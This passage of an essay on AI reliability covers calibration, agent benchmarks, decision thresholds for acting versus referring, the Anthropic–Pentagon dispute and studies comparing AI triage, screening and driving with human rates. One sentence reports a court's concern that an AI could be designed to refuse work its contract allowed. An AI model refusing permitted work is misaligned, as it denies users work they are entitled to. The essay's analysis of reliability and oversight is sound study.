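Predictability also has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means giving correct answers higher ratings than wrong ones. The paper's overall predictability score, based on the Brier score, reflects both. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

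One safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations. It is kept out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant test that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps.

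Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors think this may be because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

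The consistency formula may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. An agent that fails a task all five times gets full marks for consistency, so a weak early model could score well by failing every time, and a better model that succeeds on some attempts could score lower. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That seems right for their two benchmarks, though it would be less persuasive for work where agents already succeed almost every time.

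The study also can't show whether any agent is reliable enough for high-stakes work. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so by the rule of three, even an agent with no failures on τ-bench could have a failure rate as high as 2.3%. The true upper bound would be higher, since five runs of one task are not independent trials. Each model was also tested with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and a language model judged safety. The results are good evidence that an agent can behave erratically even as its accuracy score rises.

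### Evidence that expires

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review by Pan, Hong and Xie published in September 2026, argues that a developer who claims a system is reliable must define what counts as a failure, specify the conditions of use, and produce evidence for that exact configuration. If the model, instructions, connected tools or document collection changes, the old evidence may no longer be valid, and someone must retest whatever the change affects.

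The number of trials needed is a serious problem when developers replace their models every few months. A firm that needed 300,000 trials and kept each model for six months would have to check about 1,650 answers a day, and would finish just as it replaced the model. An update can improve a system on average and still introduce a new error, so an error-free test of the old version doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. The firm could keep using the old model for longer, but it would also keep that model's known faults.

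Pan and colleagues also warn against treating counts of incidents as rates. They analysed 479 cases in which self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, and its rate of 0.083 per thousand miles was about a seventh of Zoox's. Lists of AI failures have the same problem, because almost nobody publishes how many tasks the systems completed without trouble.

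Trends need similar care. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change once they allowed for clustering in the events. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI fell by about 7% and 14% a month, and those declines could still be distinguished from no change after the same adjustment. Even a real decline is limited evidence of safety, because a car can do something dangerous without leaving autonomous mode.

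### Staged release and monitoring

If testing before release can't show that errors are rare enough, a developer can release the system gradually and keep testing it in use. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks in which a person confirms the output, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in practice. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with a lower reliability target. They wanted people to treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody would need to overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

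Real use has the great advantage of testing a system on the right questions in the right proportions, but it justifies expansion only slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen 1,000 uses without a failure should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 at only 9%. A developer with good independent reasons for confidence could expand faster, but would have to defend those reasons separately.

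Monitoring a system in use can measure error rates too low for any affordable laboratory test to measure. A service that answers a million questions a day and makes one serious error per 100,000 will make about ten a day, so a pattern should emerge within weeks. By then, though, the errors will have affected real people. Staged release limits how many people are affected, but it cannot show in advance that the first serious error will be tolerable.

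It also works only if someone notices the errors. If people detect a share d of them, the bound after n uses with no reported error becomes

3 / (d × n)

When people notice only one error in ten, 1,000 uses without a complaint are consistent with an error rate as high as 3%. An opposing lawyer may discover an invented case within days by looking it up, but a misread clause in an acquisition contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute five years later, long after the company has replaced the model. A firm can raise the share of errors that get noticed by having experts recheck a random sample of finished work, but it then has to pay for expert time again.

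### Arguments from structure

A developer can also break a system into parts and test each one. Suppose the AI system puts a false citation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 briefs, and a separate check misses fewer than 1 false citation in 100. If the two failures are independent, fewer than 1 brief in 100,000 reaches the court with a false citation. To show the first rate, the developer needs about 3,000 briefs without a false citation. To show the second, the check must catch all of about 300 planted false citations. Testing the parts therefore takes about 3,300 trials, compared with about 300,000 for testing the whole system, but gives slightly lower confidence.

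The saving in trials depends on the assumption that versions fail independently, which is very hard to test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Measuring directly how often two versions fail together takes about as many trials as testing the whole system, which eliminates the saving.

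This makes a second language model a doubtful checker, especially since models from different companies tend to pick the same wrong answers. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database is better because it fails for different reasons, such as a missing record. It is also simple enough to analyse. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only when a system has few interacting parts and their failures affect one another in simple ways. The lookup program meets both conditions, unlike an agent that browses the web, writes code and edits its own files.

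A developer's track record adds less than one might expect. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is, in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis,

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten models have all met their reliability target, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1-in-12 chance that the next one won't. This estimate assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that someone verified their successes.

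*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that even expensive analyses often turn out to be wrong when they claim that accidents are extremely improbable. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) nevertheless argues against abandoning measurement, because it is feasible in some cases and developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is feasible for the citation lookup, because a law firm can plant 300 false citations and count how many the lookup misses, even if the firm will never know as precisely how often its briefs misuse a real case.

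## Should the reliability we demand rise with the stakes?

A law firm that has measured how often its citation lookup fails still has to decide how many failures it can accept. Most people would say this depends on the case. A lookup that is good enough for a $500 dispute over a deposit may not be good enough for an appeal that decides whether a family keeps its home. Decision theory largely supports this view and gives a formula for how sure a system must be before acting. But under the same formula, higher stakes sometimes lower the confidence required.

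### The confidence threshold

Suppose an AI system gives an answer that has probability q of being right. Acting on a right answer gains B, and acting on a wrong one loses L. The alternative is to refer the case to a person who always gets it right, at a net cost of c. Acting is better than referring when

qB − (1 − q)L > −c

which rearranges to

q > (L − c) / (B + L)

With B = 1 and c = 0, a loss of 99 requires 99% confidence, and a loss of 999 requires 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the confidence targets they want in tests.

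The net cost c allows for the fact that a reliable person also secures the gain. If the person's time costs h, then c = h − B, and the condition becomes

1 − q < h / (B + L)

The chance of error must be smaller than the price of a referral (h) divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong outcome (B + L). For the company with the acquisition contracts, h is $1,200 of a lawyer's time and B + L is $50 million, so the break-even error rate is about 1 in 42,000.

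This is a version of Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern recognition system to trade errors against refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule this way: a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. The paper adds that the loss from abstaining can be hard to state, for instance when errors and refusals cause different kinds of loss. An organisation can instead set a maximum error rate for the answers the system gives, then let it answer as many cases as possible within that limit. The same paper proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer the cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off and refer the rest.

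The cut-offs can differ, though, and a limit on the average error rate can allow answers that are too risky individually. If a system gives 90 answers with a 0.5% chance of error and ten with a 5% chance, its average error rate is 0.95%, which meets a 1% limit. But if a wrong answer loses 99 times what a right one gains, and c is zero, each of the ten riskier answers should have gone to a person.

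The formula also distinguishes two meanings of "high stakes." If the gain and the loss both become a thousand times larger and c is zero, the threshold stays at 99%, because only their ratio matters. But a lawyer's hour costs about the same in a large case as in a small one, and when h is fixed, raising the stakes a thousandfold cuts the acceptable error rate to a thousandth of what it was. Demanding more reliability in bigger cases therefore makes sense mainly because a check costs so little compared with what it protects.

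### When the stated confidence is wrong

The threshold applies to the true probability that an answer is right, but a system can only report an estimate of it. Suppose a system reports 99.5% confidence, but only 97% of the answers it gives at that level are right. If the firm gains 1 from each right answer and loses 99 from each wrong one, it expects to gain 0.5 per answer but loses 2 on average.

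Higher stakes make it harder to verify a model's stated confidence. By the rule of three, showing that a stated confidence of 99.9% is accurate takes about 3,000 answers at that confidence, all of them right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns developers not to present a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless they have validated it for the task and setting. It also advises against relying on such wording alone for high-stakes decisions.

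A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it puts cases in the right order. Franc and colleagues show that the correct order is enough to build the best strategy, so a firm could choose a cut-off by comparing the scores with its own checked work, without treating them as literal probabilities. This doesn't help with confidently wrong answers, which rank near the top.

### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

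Philosophers made a version of this argument long before chatbots existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science. His reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk.

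On Rudner's view, a developer who trains a chatbot to answer above some level of confidence makes an ethical judgment on behalf of every user. *Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas's (2009) modern version of the argument, which holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly. A chatbot's developer can't easily do this, because the same model answers both trivia questions and questions about drug doses.

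Jeffrey's reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) centres on this difficulty. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will give the wrong answer for one of them, and always using the strictest standard would be too strict for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide what to do.

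A chatbot that reported probabilities could likewise serve both a law student curious about landlords' duties and the lawyer whose client fell on the broken stair. But Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 97%, which again requires a judgment about how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

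Rudner's objection is a serious problem when an adviser may be miscalibrated, though it makes little practical difference when the adviser is well calibrated. The developer has to decide whether the evidence of calibration is good enough to print "97%" beside an answer, and a mistake about that figure does more harm in a hospital than in a quiz. So although Jeffrey's proposal leaves users free to weigh their own losses, the developer still has to make a value judgment about when to publish the number.

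### Do the stakes change what a person knows?

A later debate is about whether the stakes affect knowledge as well as action. In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Lloyd (2026) imagines a host who puts two similar sandwiches in the fridge and remembers that the one on the right is nut-free. Then a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy. Purists say the host should now act differently but still knows which sandwich is nut-free, because the evidence hasn't changed. Supporters of pragmatic encroachment say the host may no longer know. Stanley defends such a view in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*, arguing that what people know depends partly on how much is at stake for them.

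Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, use a well-known case about a bank. A man sees a long queue on Friday and considers coming back on Saturday. He was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he seems to know that it will be open. In a second version he has the same evidence, but an important cheque will bounce if he turns out to be wrong. Their argument goes like this:

1. Knowledge doesn't require certainty, so the man knows in the first version that the bank will be open.
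2. If the stakes can't affect knowledge, he knows it in the second version too, and so he knows that waiting until Saturday will have the best outcome.
3. Anyone who knows that an option will have the best outcome is justified in taking it.
4. But with so much at stake he isn't justified in waiting. He should go in and check.
5. So he doesn't know in the second version, and the stakes can affect knowledge.

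The third step is the easiest to resist. A purist can say that the man knows the bank will be open but should check anyway, because knowing something still leaves a small chance of being wrong. Fantl and McGrath find this absurd. They point out that someone deciding whether to cross a frozen pond doesn't weigh the fact that the ice will hold against the risk that it won't. But they acknowledge that their own view is also awkward, because it implies that a person who has checked the bank's hours carefully may not know what a less careful person knows, just because the careful person has more to lose.

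In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) thinks that people lose knowledge when they face long odds, meaning a possible loss that is large compared with the gain. He adds that they often lose it when checking first would be trivial. This view fits the threshold formula better than one based on high stakes alone, because the formula depends on the ratio of loss to gain and on how much effort a check takes.

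On all these views, the tenant's lawyer should open the judgment before citing it. The views differ over what an AI adviser can properly claim. A purist would have the developer keep the stakes out of the probability, test its calibration, and let users set their own thresholds for acting. If the probability is miscalibrated, users have faulty evidence, and acting more cautiously can only partly offset that. Elsewhere, Fantl and McGrath say that a person knows something only if the gap between their evidence and certainty makes no difference to what they should do. On that test, the law student might learn a rule from a chatbot while the lawyer, reading the same answer, does not, because doubt about the chatbot's calibration could affect what the lawyer should do without affecting what the student should do.

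Fantl and McGrath read Stanley as letting the stakes change the evidence and the probability too. They object that a large bet on a die doesn't make a six any less likely. An AI adviser that worked this way would also be hard to use, because if it lowered its stated probability for an important case and the lawyer then applied a strict threshold, the stakes would be counted twice. It is therefore better for an adviser to keep probability separate from the stakes, as the purist does, whichever view of knowledge is correct.

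### Targets in engineering and law

Engineers have applied the principle for decades. American and European guidance for large aircraft ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the severity of its effects:

| Effect of the failure | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

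Butler and Finelli explained that nobody can show by testing that software meets the last of these. Aviation authorities therefore require a more rigorous development process when a software fault could have worse effects, rather than a measured failure rate for the software.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the first level allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the fourth allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Suppose a chemical plant would overheat once every ten years, and its owners will tolerate an explosion once every 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in the second level. This target applies to the whole safety function,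 including sensors and valves. An unreliable controller can be acceptable if a reliable shutdown system backs it up.

The EU's AI Act also sorts uses by their stakes, but it doesn't set error rates. It bans a few uses and puts others, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, in a high-risk tier. Article 9 requires the providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life so that the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and override the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Many of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

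Tiers like these are easier to administer than a separate threshold for every decision, but they match the stakes only roughly. A legal research tool generally belongs in the high-risk tier when a judge uses it but not when a tenant's lawyer does, although the tenant could lose her claim because of an invented precedent in either case.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2026 the US military and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disputed who should set the reliability threshold. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems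 more reliable. He also refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, but his objection to that was mainly about rights, and better reliability would not answer it.

Amodei gave no error rate or target, so outsiders can't check his claim. The claim still carries some weight because it went against the company's commercial interest. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* values the threatened Pentagon contract at up to $200 million.

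Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said earlier on the day of Amodei's statement that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But he insisted that the department be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and gave Anthropic until the next day to agree. Otherwise, it would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk. After Amodei refused, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that designation. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic repeated that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American soldiers and civilians.

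The courts have since divided over the government's response. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. Neither ruling settles how reliable an autonomous weapon should be.

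The Pentagon's position is close to Jeffrey's: the supplier provides the system and the user weighs the consequences. That arrangement works best when the supplier can give the user a trustworthy failure rate for the intended use, but Amodei's statement didn't include one. The arrangement also leaves out the civilians who would bear many of the losses and have no say in the contract.

### Emergency triage

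Emergency triage, the decision about who needs immediate hospital care, is a clearer test of how models weigh one kind of error against another. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, failed to send more than half of emergency cases to hospital. It advised some patients with life-threatening conditions, such as impending respiratory failure, to see a doctor within a day or two. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the cause was poor medical judgment or too little weight given to missed emergencies.

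The researchers reused the earlier study's written cases. The main set had 576, of which physicians had classed 64 as clear emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which the patient needed urgent attention but perhaps not an emergency department. In a broader set of 1,248 cases, these and similar ones counted as emergencies, which brought the number of emergencies to 640. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning.

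In one query, a model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, it decided whether the patient should go. The first query didn't mention costs, so that they would not influence the estimate. An adviser that wants to minimise expected cost should send a patient to hospital when the probability of an emergency exceeds

F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of an unnecessary visit and M is the cost of a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is one in 11, or about 9%. By comparing each model's decisions with its own estimates, Yamin and colleagues could work out which cost ratio best explained its behaviour.

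The models were very good at ranking patients. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the main models at high reasoning gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time in the main set and 88% to 94% of the time in the broader one. Their default decisions varied more. In the main set, ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital, while the newer models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the others.

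Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to which of these is better. On the main set, ChatGPT Health's rates amount to about 84 errors, of which 33 are missed emergencies and 51 are unnecessary visits. An adviser that caught every emergency but sent 28% of the others for emergency care would make about 143 errors, all unnecessary visits. It would look less accurate but be the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

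Yamin and colleagues then told the models how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary visits, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught in the main set rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary visits. Most other models also moved in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely, while Claude models adjusted less than instructed, particularly at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed when they did little or no reasoning.

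Without instructions, the tested models' implied priorities ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that installs a model without stating its priorities therefore accepts a trade-off that its doctors didn't choose and can't easily predict. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for priorities before it gives advice, or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first.

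Most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated, so applying the 9% threshold to their estimates could put the cut-off in the wrong place. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a sample of its own cases, decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, and find the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted total of errors. This can work as long as the rankings remain informative and the relationship between the estimates and outcomes stays stable.

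The study is good evidence that instructions about priorities can greatly change a model's decisions, but much weaker evidence that any of the models is safe for triage. The cases were written descriptions, with 16 versions of each, so the 64 clear emergencies appear to come from only four basic cases. Even 64 independent cases without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 5%. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, so priorities don't fully explain its failures. The researchers couldn't investigate this directly because the version in the earlier study is no longer available and its instructions were never public.

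### When waiting is dangerous too

The triage threshold shows that high stakes do not always require high confidence. The worse a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit, the more confident an adviser should be before telling a patient to stay at home, and the less confident it needs to be before sending one to hospital. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the adviser should send a patient to hospital on a 10% chance of an emergency, but should be about 91% sure that there is no emergency before telling anyone to stay at home.

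Referral can also be dangerous in itself. Imagine a nurse at a remote clinic with a very ill patient and a doctor six hours away. An AI system recommends a drug. The right drug given now would gain 20 and the wrong one would lose 80. The doctor would choose correctly, but the patient may deteriorate before then. The first formula gives these thresholds:

| Net cost of waiting for the doctor | Confidence needed to act now |
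|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 80 or more | None |

If the nurse had to be 99% confident before acting because a life was at stake, she would wait in all three situations. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case can go wrong in the same way. If waiting means a loss of 50 and the wrong drug means a loss of 80, a nurse following that policy would wait, even when the system is 99% likely to be right and acting would gain 19 on average. Jeffrey thought this policy was too cautious as a general rule. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but couldn't say when.

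A low threshold doesn't mean the nurse should trust the system. At 30%, acting on its answer is only better than waiting, and the nurse may have a third option, such as phoning another doctor or giving a safer drug. The probability must also be realistic. If the system reports 60% and the true figure is 20%, the nurse should still wait when the harm from waiting is 50.

The harm caused by waiting for a doctor depends partly on the hospital's own choices. If a hospital dismisses its night doctors, referral becomes slower and more dangerous, and a less reliable AI system then passes the test. Before it accepts the lower threshold, the hospital should work out what it would cost to keep a doctor on call.

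## Is it enough for an AI system to make fewer errors than people do?

Doctors on call at night make some wrong decisions, and so do lawyers who review acquisition contracts. An AI system with a worrying error rate may still be the better choice if the people it would replace have a higher one. Most of the usual replies to this argument change the calculation without refuting it. But the comparison requires a measured human error rate, which is often unavailable.

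### Comparing the AI with the person who would otherwise decide

Suppose an error loses the same amount, L, whoever makes it. Delegating to the AI system is then better when

AI error rate × L + AI running cost < human error rate × L + human running cost

If the running costs are equal, L cancels, and the AI should decide whenever its error rate is lower than the person's. The answer is the same for a $500 deposit and a $50 million acquisition, so high stakes alone are no reason to keep a person in charge.

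The table shows the total expected cost per contract, assuming that the AI system misreads a critical clause once in 10,000 contracts and costs almost nothing to run, and that a lawyer's review costs $1,200.

| Reviewer | Error rate | If an error loses $50 million | If an error loses $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Typical lawyer | 1 in 5,000 | $11,200 | $1,400 |
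| Very careful lawyer | 1 in 50,000 | $2,200 | $1,220 |

The earlier break-even rate of about 1 in 42,000 applies when the AI system is compared with a lawyer who never errs. A rate of about 1 in 4,500 is enough to match the typical lawyer.

The very careful lawyer is five times as accurate as the AI system, but her time costs more, so she is the better choice only when an error would cost more than $15 million. High stakes therefore favour whichever is more accurate, the person or the AI.

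### Language models and physicians

The medical study *First, do NOHARM* directly compares language models with professionals. Its 100 cases are based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

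The researchers then had 101 American generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The order varied at random. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out. If physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' original plans and the model's, because each included things the other missed.

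This is good evidence that the best models write more complete plans than generalists do, but weaker evidence that they make safer decisions. The grading was strict about anything left unstated, so a doctor who would routinely arrange a follow-up visit lost marks for not writing it down. The researchers also built the list of actions from the suggestions of eight language models, so a good idea that only a human would have had may have earned no marks. And they compared physicians with models only on the overall score, so there is no physician rate of potentially severe error to compare with the models' rates.

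The choice of physicians also matters. The study tested generalists on questions they would normally refer to specialists, and specialists helped write the answer key. Generalists are the wrong baseline for a patient who can see a specialist next week, but a much better one for a patient whose only alternative is a generalist.

### Mammograms and driverless taxis

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, measured what happened to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI software assigned each scan to one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers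 randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but with counts this small, the true effect could range from a third fewer cancers to nearly a fifth more. The researchers set out to test whether the AI process was meaningfully worse, and the trial shows that it was not.

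That is still a strong result, because the AI process needed less work. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% cut in radiologists' reading. The AI process also caught a larger share of cancers than standard reading, which caught 73.8%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the same specificity for both, 98.5%. So the process was at least about as accurate and took less of the radiologists' time, which is enough to pass the test above. But a radiologist still read every scan. The trial supports letting software decide how many people should look at a mammogram, but it didn't test letting software make the diagnosis alone.

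Waymo has delegated much more, since its taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

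This research came from Waymo, so an independent check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes.

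None of the Waymo crashes in that study was fatal, but this is weak evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance.

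Waymo crashes injure people less often partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, though they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

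The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a bar. Waymo has compared how well its system avoids collisions with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average is the right baseline for estimating how a city's road safety would change if Waymo replaced a cross-section of the city's drivers. It is too generous to Waymo if the passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a careful professional driver.

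The records of the MASAI software and Waymo's driving system show how much evidence it can take to justify delegation, although neither is a large language model and their records don't show how often a chatbot is wrong. In both cases, researchers counted real harm and compared it with a human rate from the same population or the same cities. MASAI took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the final results, by which time a law firm that changed its language model every six months would have been on its tenth.

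### When AI errors cost more

The simple comparison assumes that an AI system's errors are no worse than a person's. If its average error on a large contract costs three times as much as a lawyer's, its expected loss rises from $5,000 to $15,000 and the typical lawyer becomes the better choice, although she errs twice as often. The formula can handle this by giving each kind of error its own rate and loss:

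e₁L₁ + e₂L₂ + e₃L₃ + …

So the objection that AI errors are worse adds considerations to the argument, and whether they change the answer depends on the evidence. In driving, the evidence mostly favours driverless cars. Teoh said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do. Jang found that the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was between a fifth and just over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A language model classified the crashes for that study, but its mistakes would have made this difference look smaller than it was. Driverless cars were also rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle.

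Strange errors can do serious harm even if they are rare. Teoh and colleagues recall a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. Unfamiliar errors are also more likely to get past safeguards designed for human mistakes. A lawyer checking a junior colleague's brief looks for weak arguments and may not think to check whether the cited cases exist. The comparison should therefore use error rates after checking, and the AI system's rate may be higher even if it made fewer errors to begin with.

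Correlated errors are another risk, because a thousand hospitals failing on the same day can do more than a thousand times the harm of one hospital failing. Human errors are correlated too, as when a generation of doctors learns the same mistaken treatment, so only the extra correlation from using a single model counts against delegation.

### When nobody is sure of the rates

If there is a 50% chance that the AI system's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, its expected loss on a large contract rises to $27,500, above the typical lawyer's $11,200. The company should then keep the lawyer, even though there is also a 50% chance that the AI is twice as accurate. The company can account for this uncertainty by putting the average of the possible rates into the same formula, so uncertainty doesn't refute the argument either. But I think it is the strongest practical reason not to delegate many high-stakes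 decisions yet.

This reason is weaker where people make many mistakes. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 trials without an error to show that an AI system beats a person who is wrong in 5% of cases, and about 15,000 to show that it beats the typical lawyer. This is partly why Waymo could show an advantage in crashes long before anyone could say much about deaths. A task that experts often get wrong may therefore be a better early candidate for delegation than one they almost always get right, as long as someone can find out the right answer afterwards.

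### Questions and blame

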